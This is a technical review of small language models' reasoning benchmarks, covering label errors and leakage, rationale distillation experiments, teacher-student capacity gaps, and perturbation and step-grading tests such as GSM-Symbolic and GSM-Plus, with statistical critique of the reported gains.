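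Wrong labels can also help reveal leakage, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong label it has not seen. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a small model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether the benchmark items had leaked into the model's training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

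This would work less well on SVAMP, because a model can often reach a wrong recorded answer by doing the obvious calculation. In the cookie problem, a model can get the recorded answer of 2 by dividing 28 by 14, even if it hasn't memorized the problem.

There is evidence that some SNLI and ANLI text was in training data, but no evidence that it raised the scores of the two models Madaan and colleagues examined. Their test did not cover SVAMP or CommonsenseQA, and GSM1k was modelled on a different collection, so these results can't rule out leakage of either benchmark. Searching for leaked SVAMP questions would be difficult, because a match might come from another variation of the same seed problem, with a different answer. The answers to the CommonsenseQA validation questions, which most papers use, have been public for years.

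## What accuracy gains show when small models are trained on these benchmarks

Faulty labels and leaked items can distort a single score, but they matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same small model, because both are scored on the same test. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues raised the scores of small models on all four benchmarks by also training them on reasoning text from a large model. The details of the experiment allow more than one explanation for the gains, the most obvious being that the small models learned to reason from the large one.

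### How rationale distillation works

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Often these outputs are only answers. Hsieh and colleagues also used the teacher's rationales, which are the reasoning steps it writes before an answer. Their teacher was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and their students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion. The method has three steps:

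1. Show PaLM about ten solved examples with written reasoning, then have it write a rationale and an answer for every training item.
2. Train the student on two tasks. If a marker at the start of the input asks for a label, the student has to give the answer. If the marker asks for a rationale, the student has to reproduce PaLM's.
3. At test time, ask only for the label.

Training minimizes a combined error,

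L = L_label + λL_rationale,

where each term grows as the student gives less probability to the correct text, and λ sets the weight of the rationale task. In the instructions for their code, Hsieh and colleagues recommend weighting the two tasks equally, which amounts to λ = 1.

The student therefore writes no rationale when it predicts a label, and it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary fine-tuned model. If the rationales helped, they did so by changing the student's parameters during training.

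In the main experiments, the student learned answers from human labels and rationales from PaLM. PaLM generated the rationales without seeing those labels, so some presumably supported a different answer from the label.

### Results for the smallest student

The table shows accuracy for the T5 model with 220 million parameters, trained on all available data. GPT-NeoX is a smaller teacher, with 20 billion parameters.

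| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38% | 43.58% | 62.19% | 62.63% |
| Labels, and GPT-NeoX's rationales as a separate task | 89.12% | 48.15% | 63.25% | 63.00% |
| Labels, and PaLM's rationales as a separate task | 89.51% | 49.58% | 63.29% | 65.50% |
| PaLM's rationale followed by the label, as one text | 88.88% | 43.50% | 61.37% | 63.00% |

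In the last row, the student had to write out its reasoning before it answered, as in chain-of-thought prompting. It did no better on ANLI than the student trained on labels alone, and slightly worse on CommonsenseQA. If it had learned to reason like PaLM, writing out the steps should have helped. The result doesn't prove that it learned nothing about reasoning, though, because a model this small may write a faulty rationale and then follow it to the wrong answer.

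Rationales also reduced the amount of training data the student needed. A student trained with rationales on an eighth of the e-SNLI training pairs beat one trained without them on all the labels. The same was true with a quarter of the data for ANLI, three quarters for CommonsenseQA and four fifths for SVAMP.

In the paper's best-known results, small models beat PaLM. The T5 model with 770 million parameters did so on ANLI after training on 80% of the data. On e-SNLI, the smallest student needed only 0.1% of the training set, or about 550 pairs, to beat PaLM. It is much more likely to have learned what SNLI's writers meant by "neutral", and some of the wording that gives away the label, than how to draw inferences that PaLM couldn't. PaLM could learn the writers' habits only from the examples in its prompt.

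### Which gains exceed the noise

Hsieh and colleagues averaged each result over four training runs and used only round 1 of ANLI. The next table compares the gains from PaLM's rationales with the sampling error of the tests.

| | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 9,824 | 1,000 | 1,221 | 200 |
| Gain, in points | 1.13 | 6.00 | 1.10 | 2.87 |
| Extra correct answers per run | 111 | 60 | 13 | 6 |
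| Standard error of one run's score | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Gain needed with one run of each version | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Gain needed with four runs of each, at best | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The last two rows give the smallest gain that would be significant at the 5% level if the results of any two runs had a correlation of 0.5 across questions. Averaging four runs can at most halve this threshold, because every run uses the same test questions.

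The gains on e-SNLI and ANLI are clearly larger than the noise. The gains on CommonsenseQA and SVAMP fall just short of even the lower threshold. They might also be significant if the runs agreed more than I have assumed, but SVAMP's threshold should be higher because its problems come in related groups.

 The direction of the results counts for something as well, since both teachers' rationales raised the score on every benchmark.

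Over four runs on SVAMP, the student got 501 of 800 answers right when trained on labels alone, 504 with GPT-NeoX's rationales and 524 with PaLM's.

### The ANLI gain and the hypothesis-only score

ANLI had the largest gain, but from a low starting point. The student's score, corrected for guessing, rose from 0.15 to 0.24. The student's final accuracy of 49.58% almost matches the 49.7% that a RoBERTa model reached on round 1 in 2019 without seeing the contexts.

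RoBERTa's result shows that a model can score about 50% from the hypotheses alone, so the six extra points might reflect better knowledge of how ANLI's writers phrased their hypotheses. The matching scores don't show that the T5 student ignored the contexts, because the two models aren't directly comparable. RoBERTa was larger and had trained on all three rounds of ANLI and several other datasets, while the student had only the training items from round 1.

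The contexts may have contributed to the gain, because PaLM's rationales presumably refer to them and a student model must read the context to reproduce such rationales. Training the same T5 model on the same items without the contexts would test this directly. If that model scored close to chance, the gain would be much better evidence of inference.

### Related problems in the SVAMP split

When Patel and colleagues trained on SVAMP, they kept all ten or so variations of a seed problem together, in either the training set or the test set. Hsieh and colleagues don't say how they divided the problems. They set aside a fifth for testing, which could be a random sample or one of the five seed-based groups that Patel and colleagues used.

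With a random split and 720 training problems, a typical test problem would have six or seven other variations of the same seed problem in the training set. The chance of it having none would be about 0.28⁹, or one in 100,000. Random splits of SVAMP are easy to find. ChilleD's *SVAMP*, a copy of the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, puts 70% of the problems in the training file. The accompanying note gives only this ratio and "seed 42", a starting value for a random number generator that is unrelated to the seed problems.

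Any overlap would affect both the student trained on labels alone and the one trained with rationales, so it casts more doubt on the 65.50% than on the 2.87-point gain. It could still affect the gain, because a rationale for one variation may help with another that has the same story.

When Hsieh and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter student on PaLM's answers instead of human labels, it scored below PaLM on SVAMP. It caught up after they added the 2,305 problems in ASDiv to the training data. But all of SVAMP's seed problems come from ASDiv, so the student had now trained on the original version of every test problem, however SVAMP was split.

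### Scrambled rationales

If student models learn to reason from rationales, it should matter whether the rationales make sense. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this on CommonsenseQA and two other sets of multiple-choice questions. They gave the teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer and had it write a rationale. They then trained three small models to write the rationale before or after the answer.

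One example question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The rationale is that bodybuilders usually have more strength, which could help them throw faster. For the scrambled version, Wadhwa and colleagues reordered the words of the rationale. In another version, they kept only the 15 tokens that had most influenced the answer of a model trained to write the rationale first. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster".

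| CommonsenseQA accuracy after learning to write | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.3% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
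| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

All three student models did best on all three sets of questions when the answer came before the rationale. A rationale that follows the answer can't influence it at test time, so these students, like those of Hsieh and colleagues, gained accuracy without writing out their reasoning first.

Scrambling a rationale that followed the answer lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, which is within the noise for a test of about 1,200 questions. Accuracy fell drastically when the scrambled rationale came before the answer, probably because the student had to produce a long string of disordered words first.

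The content of the rationale still mattered. Words that were only similar to the answer gave almost no benefit. Adding meaningless placeholder tokens before the answer, which gives a model more computation, sometimes improved GPT-2's accuracy substantially, but never more than real rationales did. A plausible explanation is that the useful words connect the question with the answer. A student model that learns to associate bodybuilders with strength, and strength with fast throws, can use those facts on other questions even if it never learned the argument. This explanation fits CommonsenseQA well, since most of its questions depend on a few such facts.

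The comparison between the two positions has a weakness, however. The teacher knew the answer when it wrote the rationale, and the rationale in the baseball example begins by stating it. A student that learned to write such a rationale before the answer would still give its answer in the first few words and then justify it. If many of the rationales were like this, we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when a student works towards an answer it hasn't yet given.

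Wadhwa and colleagues did not test NLI or arithmetic, so their results suggest another explanation for the gains on ANLI and SVAMP but don't establish it. Repeating the experiment of Hsieh and colleagues with PaLM's rationales scrambled would test that explanation. If the six-point gain on ANLI remained, it could not have come from the logic of the rationales.

### Tasks where written steps help

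The best reply to these findings is that commonsense questions need too little reasoning for the order of the steps to matter, and that a student might have to write the steps down on a task with more of them. *Skip-Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. They trained two very small students, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and T5 with 60 million, on rationales from an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. One version wrote out all its reasoning and another learned to skip it. They also tried the method of Hsieh and colleagues.

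| Task | Student | Writes all steps | Skips all steps | Separate label and rationale tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | GPT-2 | 21.3% | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| | T5 | 45.3% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | GPT-2 | 56.9% | 100% | 94.7% |
| | T5 | 60.0% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions on general knowledge | GPT-2 | 58.2% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| | T5 | 56.0% | 58.8% | 58.4% |
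| SVAMP | GPT-2 | 10.7% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| | T5 | 9.0% | 9.7% | 8.3% |

On the letter task, both students did much worse when they answered without writing the steps. Answering directly requires finding several letters at once and putting them together, which Chen and colleagues think is too much for a small model to do internally.

Not every task with several steps needs written reasoning. The student models did far better without it when tracking swapped objects, even though each step in that task depends on the one before. The stories in the task are all very similar, so the models may have learned to produce the answer directly.

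The SVAMP rows can't show which kind of task SVAMP is. The scores are all close to the 11.7% that Patel and colleagues got by always choosing the most common equation template, so these students had learned too little for the choice of method to matter much. The T5 student of Hsieh and colleagues scored above 60%, partly because it was almost four times as large. It may also have had an easier task. In the carpet example, the answer is the expression (11 × 15) − 16, not 149, so a student that learns to answer this way doesn't need to calculate.

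Chen and colleagues also report identical scores for students trained on answers alone and students trained on full rationales, for both models and all seven tasks. One set of scores is probably a mistake, so their results can show what happens when a student skips its reasoning, but not whether training on rationales helped it.

### Gains from learning how to answer

A student can also improve by learning to give answers in the expected form. In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025) trained students to match the probabilities a teacher gave to each possible next token, which convey more information than the teacher's text alone. They did this with and without rationales in the training data, then tested the students on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks.

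Distillation raised Qwen-1.8B's average accuracy from 17.8% to 23.1% without rationales and to 24.4% with them. Its teacher, Qwen-7B, averaged 47.4%. With Llama2-7B as the student, distillation improved the average only when the data included rationales.

Some of the largest gains have little to do with reasoning, because the student model apparently learned to choose one of the answer options but not how to find the right one. In one task, the model must pick which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. Qwen-1.8B initially scored 9.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After distillation it scored 48.4% without rationales and 51.2% with them, both close to chance. On a three-option version of the object-swapping task, it rose from 10.8% to 32.8% without rationales and 32.0% with them, again about what guessing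 would give.

The reported scores for the distilled models are also somewhat too high, because Do and colleagues saved each student 20 times during training, evaluated every saved version and reported the best score. They did not select the undistilled model's score this way.

### When a stronger teacher produces a weaker student

PaLM's rationales helped student models more than GPT-NeoX's did on every benchmark, which suggests that students learn more from a better teacher. Later studies found exceptions. Researchers attribute these to a capacity gap, meaning the teacher is so much more capable than the student that the student can't learn from it effectively.

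Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B. They also compared a teacher that writes long, reflective solutions (QwQ-32B-Preview) with one of the same size that writes short ones (Qwen2.5-32B). The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, which range from school to competition problems.

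| Student | Large teacher | Small teacher | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9% | 20.4% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 33.0% | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 42.3% | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5% | 53.0% | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5% | 18.5% | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 33.1% |
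| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 25.1% | 35.2% | 31.5% |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions than from long ones, and the smallest also did better with the small teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the knowledge to follow a strong teacher's reasoning. In support of this, long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics less than a general model of the same size. Qwen2.5-3B did better with a mixture than with either kind alone, averaging 45.9% when a fifth of its training solutions were long and the rest short.

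The smaller differences in the table don't mean much. Two of the five benchmarks appear to have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others in the average, so one problem can move it by 0.7 or 0.5 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, two competition problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point difference between long and short solutions.

A more serious problem is that the table compares the students only with one another. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same data and also tested the students before distillation. In most cases, distillation had lowered their accuracy, and a teacher that seemed better for a small student had often just lowered it less.

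Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which students had more to learn, with the teachers' average accuracy more than 30 points above the students'. They also changed two other conditions by making every student smaller than its teachers and using all of each teacher's correct solutions. Li and colleagues had used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed a natural advantage of the stronger teacher.

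Distillation now helped in most cases. When the teachers differed in size, it worked consistently on 11 of the 15 tasks, and eight of these showed signs of a capacity gap. When the teachers differed in the length of their solutions, it worked on ten tasks, and only two showed such signs. On tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher produced students that were as good or better, largely because it supplied more correct solutions. On the two tasks where it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, its advantage mostly disappeared once both teachers contributed the same number.

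The capacity gap appeared in eight of 11 tasks, so it may be fairly common when teachers differ in size. But most results come from a single run, and each task had only about 100 test questions, which would give a standard error of 4.6 points at 70% accuracy. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with three runs each and found no capacity gap that was consistent across runs.

None of these studies of the capacity gap used SVAMP, CommonsenseQA, e-SNLI or ANLI, but the missing comparison matters for those benchmarks too. The T5 models of 2023 could hardly do the tasks before fine-tuning, so training on labels alone was a sensible baseline. Many small models can now do them without further training. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, solved 71.3% of its SVAMP test problems before any fine-tuning. With such a model, training on rationales could give a higher score than training on labels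 alone even if both had lowered the model's original score.

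## Checking the reasoning behind small models' answers

The distillation experiments measured success by accuracy, so a student model that had learned to guess well could get the same score as one that had learned to reason. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at more than the models' final answers.

### Four cases behind one score

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound. Accuracy measures only whether the answer is right, so it doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning.

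*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of a right answer with unsound reasoning. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15 and gives the product as 12, which is the right answer even though 80 × 0.2 is 16. Sound reasoning can also be marked wrong, either because the recorded answer is wrong, as in SVAMP's cookie problem, or because the model plans the solution correctly and then makes an arithmetic error.

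Suppose that two imaginary models each solve 70 out of 100 problems:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 60 | 30 |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answer, sound reasoning | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answer, unsound reasoning | 20 | 25 |

Sound reasoning supports 86% of model A's right answers but only 43% of model B's. If the problems changed so that the sound solutions still worked but only a quarter of the lucky ones did, model A would get 62 or 63 of these 70 problems right and model B would get 40.

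People would fill in such a table differently depending on whether they count calculation as reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, divide a word problem into translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and argue that only the translation is reasoning. SVAMP's original scoring fits this view, since it gave credit for the right expression. Advani counts calculation errors as reasoning flaws, and these errors made up 60% of the flawed steps in the basic setup.

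### Grading the written steps

The most direct check is to grade each step of a written solution. Advani had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions step by step from GSM8K, ARC and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). Three commercial models then graded each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). A solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. The table shows the share of right answers that came with a flawed solution.

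| Questions from | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Advani concludes that 50% to 69% of these models' right answers rest on fundamentally flawed reasoning. That is probably too strong. A GSM8K answer is a number, so a fundamentally wrong solution gives the right one only if its errors cancel out or don't affect the result. Lucky answers should be much more common on ARC, which is multiple-choice, yet the average share of flawed solutions was slightly lower there (51.4%, against 55.4% on GSM8K). Many of the flaws must have been harmless or wrongly flagged by the judges.

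The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages 0.8 and passes. The judges agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't show people would agree with them.

Qwen's high rate is puzzling because it is a relatively strong model. Advani suggests this is because it writes longer solutions, which have more opportunities for error, but the score is an average, so extra steps lower it only if they are worse than the other steps.

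Advani tested no larger models, so the results can't show that small models are right for the wrong reasons more often than large ones. Large models write faulty steps too, at least on hard problems. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on whether graders average the steps or require all of them to be right.

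Graders also need to know the subject. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares the answers of a smaller and a larger Qwen model to one medical question. Both explanations are fluent, confident and about equally long, but they differ in a single anatomical fact, which one of them gets wrong.

Asking a small model to check its own work doesn't seem to help. In Advani's experiments, instructions to criticize or verify the reasoning steps lowered the step scores in 78% of the conditions.

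None of these studies graded reasoning steps on SVAMP, CommonsenseQA or ANLI. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) automatically evaluates written reasoning on 125 e-SNLI problems, along with the same number from GSM8K and two reading tests.

### New numbers in old problems

Researchers can also change a problem and see whether the model still solves it. This needs no grader, and it works for models that don't write out their reasoning steps.

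In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions with extra clauses that affect the answer, and a version called GSM-NoOp with an extra clause that has no effect on the answer. The table shows accuracy for some of the 25 models they tested.

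| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2b-it | 46.0% | 40.1% | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
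| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that language models copy reasoning patterns from their training data and can't reason formally. But the evidence from new names and numbers is weak. The original score comes from only 100 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for Phi-3.5-mini's 88% is about 82% to 94%, which just includes its score on the new versions. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse with new numbers.

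One of those three may be a copying error. The results table lists the basic version of Gemma-7b at 50% on the original problems and 25.6% on the new ones, but the instruction-tuned version has the same score on the new problems, with the same margin of error. Several other pairs of rows share figures in the same way.

The new numbers also tend to be larger. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a boy has between 100 and 500 toys, compared with 62 in the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three sums correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. If other templates have the same problem, arithmetic errors could account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop.

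Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. Their own test found most of the drops significant, but it treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. They accepted that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They used a statistical model that allows for some problems being harder than others, and found significant changes in eight of the 20. Chance would produce about one, so the effect is real for some small models. But four of the eight changes were no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers.

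The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2b did better when it first had to list the known quantities, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. Their only evidence was the models' outputs, and they note that a model may simply be sensitive to the prompt's format.

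The relevant extra clauses had a much larger effect on small models. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, which would mean that each clause cut its success rate by about a quarter (√(44.8/82.1) ≈ 0.74). Some drop is expected, since each additional sum is another chance for error. But Ivanova and colleagues put the model's accuracy on single sums at 92% to 95%, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop unless each clause added several calculations.

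### Clauses that shouldn't matter

In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems. SVAMP tests the same weakness by including irrelevant numbers, though its problems are shorter.

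*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the clauses are really irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replication used new clauses, written by Claude Opus 4.6, for 945 problems. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops in accuracy similar to those in 2024. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. In one of the clauses it excluded, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the remaining problems, accuracy fell by no more than two points.

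This is a good reason to doubt the size of the original drops, but GPT-5.5 kept only the clauses that it recognized as irrelevant, so the filter may have removed just those that mislead language models. ANLI did the reverse, keeping only the items that a model got wrong. A second model would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were not significant under its judgments either. It is also hard to call the kiwi problem ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi.

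The replication included no open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether today's small models ignore such clauses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made seven kinds of changes to the same 100 problems. Only the performance of GPT-4o mini, the cheaper version of GPT-4o, collapsed when distracting information was added.

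Some changes to a problem lower even large models' performance. *GSM-SEM* (2026) varies the meaning of GSM8K problems and reports performance drops of 1.1% to 4.8% for models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. With the strictest filter on the variations, the drops were 12% to 14%.

### Two problems in a row

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joins pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one example, the first problem has 27 unicorns. A third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, which makes six. In the second problem, that answer is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

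A model that solves 90% of each set of problems separately should solve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues call the difference between the actual and expected scores the reasoning gap,

Δ = S_pair − S₁ × S₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the accuracies on the separate problems. They compared a cheap and an expensive model from each of four families. The cheap ones did about as well or slightly worse on GSM8K, but their reasoning gaps were 2 to 12 times as large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80% of a set of competition problems but fewer than 60% of the chained school problems.

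Leaked test items are an unlikely explanation, because most models did equally well on the original problems and on versions with a changed number. The longer text explains some of the failures, since some models overlooked words like "each" or "per month" when the prompt contained another problem. But an unrelated first problem only slightly lowered performance on the second. Models had more trouble when they needed the first answer to solve the second problem, even if they had got that answer right.

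*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar weakness in larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. In 33% to 48% of the problem families, depending on the model, they could answer the intermediate questions separately but could not solve the full problem, even when given an outline of the solution and the intermediate answers. This suggests that difficulty combining steps is not limited to small models.

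### Credit for whole groups

In *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) made eight variations of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, including ones with larger numbers, reversed questions and irrelevant information. They report a stricter score than accuracy by counting how often a model solved both an original problem and a variation of it.

The last column of the table is this joint score divided by the accuracy on the variations. It shows how often a model that solved a variation also solved the original.

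| Model | Originals | Variations | Both right | Original also solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.4% | 8.1% | 4.0% | 49% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 25.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 71% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 93.3% | 85.6% | 81.5% | 95% |

In about half of the cases where LLaMA-2-7B solved a variation of a problem, it had failed the original. That is far better than the 13% expected by chance, but it suggests that many of its right answers did not come from a reliable method.

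Whether the changes also hurt small models' scores more depends on the measure. LLaMA-2-7B lost 5 percentage points, or 39% of its original score, while LLaMA-2-70B lost 17 points, or 29%. One of the eight variations removes necessary information, and the model is supposed to point this out. A model that always calculates an answer would fail all of these questions, which would lower its score by an eighth even if it handled every other change perfectly.

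SVAMP would allow an even stricter test, because Patel and colleagues made about ten problems from each of its 100 seed problems. A group score would be the share of seeds for which a model solves every problem. A model that always answered the pen problem with Mary's starting number would get no credit for it.

The next table uses three of the SVAMP accuracies that Ma and colleagues reported in August 2026, on the assumption that each seed has exactly ten problems. If errors were independent, the group score would be the accuracy raised to the tenth power. The group score is lowest when the errors are spread over as many seeds as possible and highest when they are concentrated in as few as possible.

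| Model | Accuracy | Lowest group score | Independent errors | Highest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7% | 0% | 15% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.3% | 43% | 56% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.2% | 72% | 75% | 97% |

Given Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, its group score could be anywhere from 0% to 82%. At 82%, the model would have answered every version of most stories correctly and every version of the others incorrectly, while at 0% it would have failed at least one version of every story. Anyone with the model's individual answers and a record of the seeds could calculate the actual score.

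Group scoring magnifies the effect of faulty items, though. *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation* (2025) corrected about 5% of SVAMP's problems. If a model with perfect reasoning missed a random 5% of the problems because of such faults, it would get full credit for only about 60% of the seeds (0.95¹⁰). Researchers would therefore need to clean the dataset first.

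With only 100 groups, the score would also be imprecise. If it were near 60%, its standard error would be about five points. Adding more variations of the same seeds would not help much. *ASyMOB* (2025), a test of symbolic mathematics, has 35,368 variations of 100 seeds, and treating them as independent makes the confidence intervals unrealistically narrow.

### A survey of 72 small models

In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) tested 72 models from six families on 14 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, science questions, everyday knowledge (including CommonsenseQA) and sorting lists of numbers. They counted a model as small if it had up to about 30 billion parameters or was a compressed version of a larger model.

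The researchers first compared ways of scoring answers, because small models often don't follow the required format. On 100 CommonsenseQA questions, people judged 69 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to be right. A program that searched the text for the answer counted 7 as right, a widely used testing package counted 76, and GPT-4o counted 70. GPT-4o's judgments matched people's on 99% of the answers, so the researchers used it to score the CommonsenseQA results. A model's reported reasoning ability can therefore depend heavily on how its answers are scored.

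| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.9% | 46.8% | – | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.3% | 84.7% | 68.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 83.5% | 67.1% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.1% | 95.4% | 82.7% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.7% | 95.1% | 83.7% | 97.3% |

The two smaller models tested on GSM-Plus scored about 16 points lower on it than on GSM8K, and the two larger ones scored 11 to 13 points lower. Here the smaller models also did worse in relative terms, losing 19% to 20% of their GSM8K scores, compared with 12% to 13% for the larger models.

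The gap was wider on MR-Ben, which tests whether models can find errors in other solutions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B scored 11, while the larger models each scored about 20. Small models can evidently solve many problems without being able to tell where a solution goes wrong, which may be why asking them to criticize their own steps did not help.

The effect of compression depended on the method. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. A four-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B needed less than a fifth of the original's memory and lost only one point on CommonsenseQA. Pruning removes parameters, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 83.5% to 51.9%. Pruned models often produced nonsense on CommonsenseQA, perhaps because their developers had retrained them mostly on GSM8K after pruning.

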